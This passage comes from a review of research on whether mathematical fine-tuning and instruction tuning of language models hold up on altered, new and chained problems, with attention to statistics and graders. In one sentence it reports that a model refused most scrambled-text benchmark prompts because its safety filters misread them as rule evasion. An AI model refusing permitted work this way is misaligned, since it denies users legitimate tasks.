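None of these measures corrects for unequal testing conditions, such as giving solved examples only to the base models, as Li and colleagues did. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a choice can matter. The study compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions, at sizes from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. Instruction tuning is further training to follow users' requests, so it is broader than fine-tuning on mathematics.

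The tests included GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) and MedCalc, a set of over 1,000 clinical calculations. The measure was Pass@20, the share of problems a model solved at least once in 20 attempts. The table shows the results for the four largest pairs, with the base model listed before the instruction-tuned model.

| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | MedCalc, no examples | MATH-500, standard grader | MATH-500, Math-Verify |
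|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 / 67.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 | 70.1 / 60.2 | 88.8 / 78.0 | 85.2 / 84.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 | 51.7 / 44.9 | 52.6 / 59.8 | 53.2 / 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 | 63.0 / 65.8 | 89.8 / 95.2 | 86.0 / 89.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 | 76.2 / 70.1 | 93.8 / 94.2 | 89.0 / 88.6 |

Without examples in the prompt, the base model scored higher than its instruction-tuned counterpart on GSM8K in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.7 points. With eight examples, the base model scored higher in four pairs and the instruction-tuned model in the other four, and no gap was larger than 7.4 points. Munjal and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns rather than on intrinsic reasoning.

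The evidence for that is weak because the two groups made their 20 attempts in different ways. The base models used chain-of-thought decoding, which forces some variety by starting each attempt with a different first token, then always picks the likeliest continuation. The instruction-tuned models sampled repeatedly at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0.05 most of the 20 attempts would be nearly the same.

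Variety among attempts can greatly raise a model's Pass@20 score. A model with a 10% chance of success on each of 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of solving the problem at least once, but only a 10% chance if all 20 attempts are identical.

The answer formats also differed. Instruction-tuned models had to put their reasoning and a short answer into JSON, a structured data format, while base models wrote freely and a small helper model extracted the answer. Something in this setup seems to have hurt the larger instruction-tuned models especially. Without examples, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 84.8% of GSM8K and the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 only 67.6%, which can hardly reflect their ability at grade-school arithmetic. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left identical sampling for future work.

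The MedCalc results are more consistent. Base models scored higher in six of the eight pairs without examples and in seven with one example. The largest gaps, however, come from suspect figures. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, two unrelated models, have identical scores in six of the seven categories without examples. In the one-example test, the row for the smallest Qwen3 base model repeats the no-example row for the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger models' results look sounder. Without examples, their base versions led by at most 10 points, under a sampling method that favoured them.

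### Graders

The last two columns of the table show scores for the same answers, graded by two different programs. With the standard grader, the Qwen3-14B base model scored 10.8 points higher than the instruction-tuned one on MATH-500. With Math-Verify, another program for checking mathematical answers, the gap was only 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. For Kimi-K2, which version scored higher depended on the grading program.

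Such disagreements arise because answers in MATH can be fractions, intervals or formulas, which can each be written in several ways. When Munjal and colleagues checked examples by hand, they found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model used a different typesetting command for the fraction. Both programs rejected "C" where the answer key had "(C)". GSM8K has less of this problem because its answers are plain numbers.

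The choice of grader can affect measured robustness even more than it affects measured accuracy. Munjal and colleagues also tested four instruction-tuned models on MATH-Perturb Hard, a set of 279 problems altered so that the original method no longer works. With the standard grader, Qwen3-14B fell from 78.0% on MATH-500 to 39.8%, losing 49% of its accuracy, while Kimi-K2 lost 19%. With Math-Verify, Qwen3-14B lost 19% and Kimi-K2 lost 27%, which reversed their robustness ranking. Munjal and colleagues treat the drops as a sign that instruction-tuned models are brittle, but they report no results for base models on this test, so the drops can't show whether tuning caused the brittleness.

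### How much could be chance?

A test contains only some of the problems that its designers might have written, and a different selection would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to estimate this uncertainty. For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy $\bar{s}$ on $n$ independent problems is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

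and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. At an accuracy of 50%, the margin is ±2.7 points for the 1,319 problems in GSM8K and ±5.9 points for the 279 in MATH-Perturb Hard. Two models tested on separate sets of 279 problems would have to differ by more than eight points before chance became an unlikely explanation. When both models attempt the same problems, comparing them problem by problem gives a narrower margin, because they tend to find the same ones hard.

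GSM-Plus has 10,552 altered problems, which would give a margin of only ±1 point if they were independent. But they come in groups of eight that share an original, and a model that misunderstands one problem in a group will often misunderstand others. If a model always got all eight right or all eight wrong, the margin would be ±2.7 points, the same as for GSM8K. Miller's correction for grouped questions nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases similarly, resampling whole questions rather than individual wordings. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

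LLaMA-2-7B's PDR is unstable. The model's accuracies and ASP imply a margin of error of at least about ±5 points, so MetaMath's six-point improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. The 27-point rise in conditional accuracy is much too large to be due to chance. Even if each group of eight variations counts as a single observation, LLaMA-2-7B's margin of error for conditional accuracy is about ±7 points.

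Repeating a test can also change the result. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Li and colleagues avoided most of this variation by setting the temperature to zero, but other studies often don't.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the effect on nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, the standard deviation of a model's score ranged from 5 to 15 points and was largest on contests of 30 or 40 problems. Running one model on different hardware changed its score on the 30-problem contest by up to eight points. Instruction-tuned models also did worse without the chat template, the standard layout that marks where a user's message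 begins and ends. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for small tests, with settings tuned separately for each model.

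## Do the gains hold on new and altered problems?

A fine-tuned model may solve a problem and fail an altered version for at least three reasons. Its training data may have contained the original or a close copy, which researchers call contamination. It may have learned a method for that kind of problem and applied it to an altered version where the method no longer works. Or the altered problem may be harder.

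Each explanation predicts different results. Contamination raises scores only on problems the model has trained on, so accuracy should fall on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. A memorised method still works on such problems and fails only when an alteration makes it wrong. Extra difficulty lowers accuracy for every solver, including one that has never seen the originals.

Several tests published since 2024 help distinguish these explanations. Most compare finished models without including the base models, so they can show that a score overstates a model's ability, but not that fine-tuning caused the overstatement.

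### Practised and unpractised problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH and alters each in two ways. The simple alteration usually changes the numbers, and the original method still works. The hard alteration, which Munjal and colleagues also used, changes only a few words but makes that method fail. Twelve PhD students wrote the altered problems, and a second annotator checked each answer. Both versions have different answers from the original, so a model can't succeed by repeating an answer it has seen. The models were given no solved examples. They also had no tools, because a program could have solved many of the problems by brute-force search.

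Of the 279 original problems, 164 come from MATH's training split, which developers may train on, and 115 come from its test split, which they should keep out of their training data. Each cell of the table gives accuracy (in per cent) on the training-split problems, followed by accuracy on the test-split problems.

| Model | Originals | Simple alterations | Hard alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 / 5.2 | 7.3 / 7.8 | 4.9 / 7.0 |
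| NuminaMath-7B | 51.2 / 33.0 | 44.5 / 33.9 | 18.9 / 14.8 |
| Mathstral-7B | 43.3 / 27.0 | 42.1 / 27.8 | 16.5 / 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.1 / 58.3 | 50.0 / 53.9 | 29.9 / 23.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 / 24.3 | 35.4 / 26.1 | 11.0 / 8.7 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 / 94.8 | 93.3 / 97.4 | 79.3 / 77.4 |

The first four are open models specialised in mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a general-purpose open model from Meta, and o1-mini is a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI. o1-mini did about equally well on the original problems in both groups, which suggests that the training problems are not inherently easier.

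The pattern is clearest for MetaMath, which solved 53 of the 164 originals from the training split but only 12 of their simple alterations. On the test split, it solved six of the 115 originals and nine of their alterations. Difficulty can't explain the drop on the training problems, because MetaMath did no worse on the altered test problems than on the originals. Most of its gain on the training problems was specific to those problems. Its training data included many rewordings of them, but rewording doesn't change the answer, so the model may have had little practice with new numbers.

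MetaMath solved very few of the problems it hadn't trained on, but its accuracy on them did not fall under the simple alterations. Its overall accuracy was 21.2% on the originals and 7.5% on the altered versions, a PDR of 64%, which taken alone would suggest that the model is extremely fragile.

MetaMath also didn't usually repeat the original problem's answer when it failed on an altered version. At least 38 problems went from right to wrong with the simple alteration, but only 13 of its 258 wrong answers matched the original answer. In most cases, the new numbers seem to have caused errors in the solution.

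Training on the training split is legitimate and doesn't inflate test scores. But MetaMath's results show how much those scores could rise if test problems leaked into the training data.

Mathstral's pattern is different. Its accuracy was 16 points higher on the training problems than on the test problems. The gap was still 14 points after the simple alterations, but only 4 after the hard ones. That is roughly what one would expect if Mathstral had learned methods from the training problems and not just the problems themselves. The evidence is weak, though, because accuracy on the hard alterations was too low to allow a large gap.

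Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a gap of 21 points on the originals, compared with NuminaMath's 18. The margin of error on both is about ±11 points, so the gaps are probably real but their sizes are uncertain. A gap like this suggests that a model has trained on these problems, or on something very close to them, at some stage. It doesn't show that task-specific fine-tuning was responsible, because the problems may have been in Llama's pretraining text or its general instruction-tuning data.

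A model may show no gap because it is capable enough not to need the practice, as is probably true of o1-mini, or because it trained on both splits. Qwen2.5-Math lost 9 points on simple alterations of the training problems and 4 points on simple alterations of the test problems. Leakage of both splits could explain these losses, but so could chance, because the samples are small.

### When the old method no longer works

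All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard altered problems than on the originals. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 27.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 94.3% to 78.5% for o1-mini. But the annotators deliberately made these problems harder, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large for brute force. Accuracy would have fallen even if no model had memorised anything, so evidence about memorised methods has to come from the wrong answers.

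In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that they were sitting in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible choices are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but the person in the middle must also present second. This is true in a third of the consecutive cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, answered 1/12 with a solution that required consecutive seats but left out the order.

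Huang and colleagues then gave Claude the same problem 20 times. It was right in half the attempts, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. The model therefore often used the correct method, even in an example chosen to illustrate the failure.

Huang and colleagues examined 20 wrong answers per model and estimate that memorisation causes about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The o1-mini figure rests on eight cases out of 20, which is compatible with a true share of about 20% to 60%, and attributing an error to memory takes some judgement. Weaker models made more ordinary mistakes, such as faulty algebra or missed cases. Huang and colleagues give no such estimate for the models specialised in mathematics.

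Huang and colleagues also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model with the simple alterations, but most improved by less than five points on the hard ones. For o1-mini, 24 hard problems went from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong. They conclude that the old solution supplies useful knowledge but also misleads the models. Some of o1-mini's changes would probably have happened anyway, because it doesn't always give the same answer twice. In a separate test that repeated one problem 20 times, it solved the problem 15 times.

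The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems will make models worse at hard alterations, since examples in a prompt work somewhat like training. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not fine-tune any models to test it.

### Newly written problems

Newly written problems test for contamination more directly, provided they are no harder than the old ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from language models, and Zhang and colleagues initially kept the set private.

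The new problems were designed to match GSM8K in difficulty, with a similar number of steps and similar-sized answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models with training data older than GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

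The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading commercial models of the time lost little or nothing. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as LLaMA-2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2's GSM8K score therefore somewhat overstated its ability, but most of that ability carried over to new problems.

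These losses are also much smaller than those in Li and colleagues' GSM-Plus study, where all 16 math SFT models scored 21 to 24 points lower on altered problems than on the originals. The two studies mostly covered different models, but if contamination inflated the math SFT models' scores by a similar amount, it would explain only part of their losses.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the inflated scores. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the GSM8K test problems. Scores tended to drop more on GSM1k for models that gave higher probabilities, but the correlation was only 0.36.

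Two mathematics models are exceptions. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral-7B trained further with RL, had one of the largest drops in score but assigned the test problems a fairly low probability. Llemma models assigned them a high probability, but their scores fell very little. Llemma's training data are public and include a small number of GSM8K problems, so a little contamination evidently does not always inflate a score.

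Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can overfit a benchmark without training on its test problems, by collecting training data that resemble the benchmark or by keeping whichever version of a model scores highest on it. Both are easy to do when fine-tuning for one task. MetaMath's training data, for example, resemble the benchmark.

### New numbers and added clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 test sets that require the same methods.

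Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on versions of problems with changed names and numbers, and most scored lower than on the originals. Google's open model Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to an average of 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%. GPT-4o barely changed, at 95% and 94.9%. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers suggest that contamination may explain the higher scores on the originals.

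The statistics behind this are disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as a fixed number. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that the comparison involves two data sets and needs a two-sample test. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions.

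Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the 50 new sets had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so its score on the originals was less than two standard deviations above the average. That gap could easily be luck. The results for the 25 models aren't independent evidence either, because every model answered the same 100 original problems. If those were slightly easier than the typical new version, most models would do better on them.

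The original GSM8K problems may well have been slightly easier, because the new versions have somewhat larger numbers. Gemma2-9B got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, roughly a quarter of the drop.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a solver that understands a problem should solve every version of it, so variation between versions is itself a sign of weakness. This is a fair point about consistency, since Gemma2-9B sometimes solved an original problem and then failed a version in which only the names had changed. But a model can be inconsistent without having trained on the test problems.

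The researchers also made problems longer by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. A second added clause gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the total to $18.

Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% with no added clause to 64.8% with one and 44.8% with two. OpenAI's o1-preview stayed above 92% throughout. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the accelerating losses in many models are a sign of pattern matching, but extra difficulty seems a simpler explanation. For example, the clause about the discount adds both a comparison and a calculation, and they note that one clause need not mean one step.

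Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for why irrelevant statements lower accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems like this, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 18.0% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

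Some models did not clearly improve even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement, although others improved considerably. The models that didn't improve still used the extra number, even though the examples showed the right method. They may have learned from ordinary school problems that every number matters.

However, awkward wording may have caused some of the errors. One problem asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. Subtracting the donated items is an understandable reading.

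### Two problems in a row

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that explicitly accounts for difficulty. Compositional GSM consists of 1,200 pairs of GSM8K problems in which the answer to the first is a number in the second. In the first problem of one pair, a third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands and two thirds of those are female, so there are six female Highland unicorns. In the second, Peter's locker holds that many cubic inches, a quarter as much as Zack's, and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's, so Timothy's holds 48.

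A model needs to get both problems right, so some loss is inevitable. One that solves 90% of each kind separately should solve about 81% of the pairs. Hosseini and colleagues define the reasoning gap as the difference between actual and expected accuracy:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{comp}} - S_1 \times S_2$$

Here $S_{\text{comp}}$ is accuracy on the pairs, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are accuracies on the first and second problems when the model receives them separately. A negative gap means the problems were harder when chained than the separate scores predict.

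Most models had a negative gap, including the four mathematics models in the study (NuminaMath-7B, Mathstral-7B and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math). Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores over 80% on the competition problems in MATH, but it solved fewer than 60% of the pairs of grade-school problems. Hosseini and colleagues describe the gap in their abstract as more pronounced in mathematics models, but in their detailed discussion they find it comparable to that of other models of similar size. Specialisation evidently didn't close the gap, but it isn't clear from these results whether it made the gap wider.

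Contamination is an unlikely cause. The second problem in each pair has a changed number, but most models given that problem alone solved it about as often as the original. Hosseini and colleagues found that some models overlooked details of the first problem, such as the word "each", when the prompt also contained a second. Even after solving the first problem correctly, some made mistakes in the second that they wouldn't have made otherwise. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that these models have become too specialised in GSM8K's format of a single self-contained question.

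### Newer models

The strongest recent models do much better on alterations like these. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* uses the same 100 original problems as GSM-Symbolic. When irrelevant sentences were added, o4-mini's score went from 98.0% to 96.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 94.3% to 94.7%, while the older GPT-4o-mini's fell from 89.3% to 68.3%. These comparisons are approximate because the scores for altered problems give more weight to heavier alterations.

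All four models in the newer study, including the small open model Phi-4-mini, also recognised problems that lacked essential information 92% to 95% of the time, according to an AI grader. Most of the models in Li and colleagues' study had failed to do this. But the three commercial models recognised only 7% to 8% of problems with an impossible premise. They usually kept calculating until they had a number, following a familiar procedure where it did not apply, as Claude did with the round table.

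*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) alters problems much more severely. It scrambles the text of problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, in 13 ways that leave the mathematics unchanged. Some reverse the letters of every word, some interleave two problems, and some write the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explains how to decode the text where needed.

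GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% across the 13 transformations and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The open models Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B lost 53% and 47%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but Golikov and colleagues attribute this to its refusal of most prompts that involved rearranging characters. They suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

The open models' losses reflect trouble decoding the altered text more than trouble with mathematics. Tokens often correspond to whole words, so separated letters are unusually hard for language models. Qwen3 scored 16% on the 2024 AIME problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, about 1% when it ran up and down columns, and 0% on some transformations that separate the letters. The models did fairly well when only words were substituted, which is closer to the alterations in other benchmarks.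 Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it reached a limit of 32,000 tokens. On one transformation, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems.

A second experiment avoided the decoding problem. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy on that problem fell in all five open models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters. Hosseini and colleagues had found that an unrelated first problem did little harm, but they used grade-school problems with short solutions. Solutions to AIME problems can run to thousands of tokens, so there is far more irrelevant text before the model reaches the last problem.

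### Comparing a model before and after training

None of the comparisons so far isolates the effect of fine-tuning. The models differ in size, pretraining and instruction tuning as well as mathematical training, and few of the studies test a mathematics model alongside its base model.

GSM-Symbolic includes one useful comparison, between Mistral-7B and Mathstral, which Mistral AI built from Mistral-7B. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave both models the same eight solved examples, which avoids the unequal prompts in Li and colleagues' study. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

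| Test | Mistral-7B | Mathstral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 original problems | 48.0 | 80.0 |
| New names and numbers | 41.1 | 74.0 |
| One added clause | 17.4 | 57.4 |
| Two added clauses | 5.5 | 35.5 |
| Irrelevant statement | 16.2 | 20.4 |

Mathstral was more accurate than Mistral on every test. Compared with their scores on problems with new names and numbers, Mistral lost 87% of its accuracy and Mathstral lost 52% on problems with two added clauses. On problems with an added irrelevant statement, Mistral lost 61% and Mathstral lost 72%. Similarly, on GSM-Plus, fine-tuning consistently reduced the losses from added steps but not those from distractors. Mathematical training may help models carry out longer calculations without helping them decide what to calculate.

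This is only one pair of models, and Mathstral's training may have involved more than SFT. The published table also appears to contain a copying error, since several base models from other families have exactly the same scores as their instruction-tuned versions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also ran a direct experiment. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause, generated from 50 templates that they kept separate from the test. Its accuracy rose slightly on test problems with one added clause and fell on those with two. (Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned a model too, Gemma2 27B, mainly to study the effect of longer training.)

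The most likely explanation for the fall is that Phi-3.5 overfitted to problems of one length. Contamination can't explain it, since the training and test templates were different. Difficulty alone can't explain it either, because the problems with two clauses were equally hard before and after the training. Mirzadeh and colleagues infer that more training data will not improve the reasoning of language models, but one small model and an average of 200 near-identical problems per template are weak evidence for such a broad claim. A fairer test would be to train the model on problems of several lengths, some with irrelevant statements, and then test it on a length left out of the training.

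## How much do model size and the base model matter?

Giving several base models the same fine-tuning shows how much the base model contributes. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. Size mattered a good deal among the smallest models, but better pretraining could make up for having only a fifth as many parameters.

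### The same training for every model

Ren and colleagues took 20,480 mathematics problems from a public collection and had Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, write solutions with long chains of thought. They used rejection sampling to keep one correct solution per problem. Each solution starts with an exploratory part and ends with a summary of the steps and the answer. The longest are 16,384 tokens.

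Training ran for eight epochs with the standard SFT loss. All the starting models were base models without instruction tuning, which makes it easier to tell abilities the training added from those it preserved.

The tests fall into four groups:

- Mathematics: MATH-500 and the 30 AIME problems of 2024.
- Other reasoning: LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects).
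- General abilities: IFEval (following explicit instructions), AlpacaEval (quality of open-ended answers), and HaluEval and TruthfulQA (truthfulness).
- Safety: HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests.

These tests measure whether training on mathematics carries over to other tasks. None of them alters a familiar problem, so a model could do well on them and still get a problem wrong when a distractor is added.

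The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training for four sizes of Qwen3 and for InternLM2.5-20B, an open model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

| Test | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | InternLM2.5 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 58.9 → 56.2 | 70.8 → 86.2 | 76.8 → 90.1 | 77.8 → 95.1 | 53.7 → 80.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.7 → 5.0 | 11.0 → 30.7 | 12.0 → 47.7 | 14.7 → 66.0 | 1.7 → 16.7 |
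| LiveCodeBench | 9.1 → 7.0 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 17.6 → 26.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 14.3 → 9.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 20.9 → 41.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 22.0 → 33.7 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 61.8 → 74.4 | 34.3 → 61.5 |
| IFEval | 35.0 → 33.7 | 49.2 → 47.7 | 54.8 → 56.6 | 64.2 → 68.9 | 51.1 → 46.9 |
| HaluEval | 41.8 → 59.4 | 50.8 → 69.4 | 50.5 → 71.3 | 54.7 → 72.8 | 60.6 → 76.1 |

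Qwen3-14B improved on every test in the table. When Ren and colleagues repeated its training with three random seeds, the final scores on these tests had standard deviations of less than two points, so the gains are not due to chance. The 8-billion-parameter model also improved on every test, though hardly at all in coding.

The training did not improve Qwen3-1.7B's performance in mathematics, coding, science or following instructions. Its score on MATH-500 fell by 2.7 points, but this is within the margin of error for 500 problems, so the training probably did no harm. Ren and colleagues describe the gains at this size as marginal or negative on all tests, but their figures show rises of 12 points on MMLU-Pro and 18 on HaluEval.

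Some of the larger gains reflect better-formed answers as well as better reasoning. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, yet Qwen3-4B scored only 14.6% before training. It must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its responses on that test averaged 12,700 tokens, against about 1,000 for Qwen3-14B. Both the training prompts and the GPQA-Diamond prompts included an instruction to put the final answer in a box. Part of the 23-point gain therefore probably came from learning to stop and answer in the required form.

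### Longer answers from smaller models

After training, the smaller models wrote longer answers than the larger ones. On MATH-500, the average was 16,800 tokens for Qwen3-1.7B, 7,600 for the 4B model, 6,600 for the 8B and 5,300 for the 14B. On AIME, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 29,900 tokens with a limit of 32,768, so most of its answers probably reached the limit.

On one number theory problem, Qwen3-1.7B found the right set of candidates early on, but then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of tokens. Qwen3-14B checked each candidate, confirmed the result by another method and answered 3. Ren and colleagues conclude that small models imitate surface features of long reasoning, such as its length and phrases, without learning to use it.

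The long format seems to be a large part of the problem. Training Qwen3-1.7B on the closing summaries alone left its MATH-500 score unchanged at 59.5%, with answers averaging 1,400 tokens. Its GPQA-Diamond score rose to 27.1%, whereas training on the full solutions had lowered it to 9.4%.

Ren and colleagues also compared what the models had learned, using 11 long solutions from the training data (about 122,000 tokens). The largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-14B, assigned a higher probability than the smallest to 89% of the tokens. The large differences in its favor often came at words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where a solution draws a conclusion or changes direction. The researchers infer that the small model learned to calculate reasonably well but did not learn when to reconsider.

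This evidence is weaker than it looks. Both models had trained on these same solutions eight times, so the larger one may simply have memorised more of them. Ren and colleagues also ranked the words by how often the large advantages occurred, which favours words common in long chains of thought. A fairer comparison would use new solutions and correct for how common each word is.

### More parameters, weaker results

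Within the Qwen3 family, the larger models were also better at almost everything before training, so we can't use those four results to separate the effect of size from that of what a model learned in pretraining. InternLM2.5-20B helps separate them because it has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but was weaker on every test in the table except HaluEval. After the same training, it was still far behind in mathematics.

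After training, Qwen3-4B is the closest match to InternLM2.5-20B, with a fifth of the parameters. The two models score within four points of each other on LiveCodeBench, GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, and Qwen3-4B scores higher on both mathematics tests.

The contrast was sharper with a training set of long solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, which demonstrate searching and checking but contain little other mathematics. Training on it raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 by 13 points and InternLM2.5-20B's by less than one. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model can reuse such procedures only if its pretraining has supplied the necessary knowledge.

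They call the deciding factor "capability", which they say includes the knowledge and representations a model acquired in pretraining as well as its parameter count. This is plausible, but they have no measure of capability independent of the results it is supposed to explain. Scores before fine-tuning are not a good substitute. InternLM2.5-20B started below Qwen3-1.7B on both mathematics tests, yet it gained 27 points on MATH-500 while the smaller model gained nothing. Gemma3-27B rose from 26.3% to 89.1%, a jump so large that its first score can hardly have reflected the knowledge it had acquired in pretraining.

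Even a very small model with a low starting score can improve a lot with training. Qwen2.5-1.5B, from an earlier generation of the Qwen family, went from 3.9% to 38.0% on MATH-500. Before training, its answers averaged 29,200 tokens, which suggests it rarely stopped. Ren and colleagues treat this result separately, as a gain from a low baseline.

Models of equal size can also perform very differently. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* reports GSM8K scores of 91.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 54.8% for Mistral-7B. The researchers credit Qwen's 18 trillion tokens of pretraining data and its extensive further training. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't show how much of the 37-point gap is due to pretraining.

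### Size and altered problems

In the GSM-Plus results, larger models lost a smaller share of their accuracy, with or without fine-tuning. Larger models also do better on Compositional GSM, which chains two grade-school problems together. Hosseini and colleagues compared a cheaper and a more expensive model from each of four families. The cheaper models did about as well or slightly worse on GSM8K, but their reasoning gap was 2 to 12 times as large. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math had nearly the same GSM8K scores but differed widely on the chained problems.

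Hosseini and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in the Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. In the smaller models, instruction tuning raised accuracy on GSM8K much more than accuracy on the pairs. In the larger ones, this difference mostly disappeared or reversed, even though developers had used similar or identical data and training methods. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning of small models is heavily optimised for GSM8K-style questions.

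Part of this contrast is arithmetic. If accuracy on single problems rises from $a$ to $b$, the expected accuracy on pairs rises from $a^2$ to $b^2$, and

$$b^2 - a^2 = (a+b)(b-a)$$

The expected gain on pairs is therefore the gain on single problems multiplied by $a+b$. A model that goes from 80% to 90% on single problems should gain 17 points on pairs, while one that goes from 40% to 70% should gain 33. Strong models should gain more on pairs than on single problems even if instruction tuning has no special benefit for them. This doesn't explain why small models gained much less on pairs, unless they started from very low scores, so they may still have overfit to GSM8K.

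*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025), a later benchmark, contains four rewordings of each of 130 high-school competition problems. The rewordings change the names, settings and variable letters but keep the numbers and answers. In one original problem, two dog walkers have 16 and 12 dogs. In one rewording, two collectors have 16 first editions and 12 signed copies, and the solution uses the same equation.

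Kirtane and colleagues tested 34 models and report that robustness improves with size, with little further gain between 32 and 70 billion parameters. Averages calculated from their figures for the 29 open models show a less regular pattern:

| Parameters | Open models | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 billion or fewer | 5 | 4.7 points |
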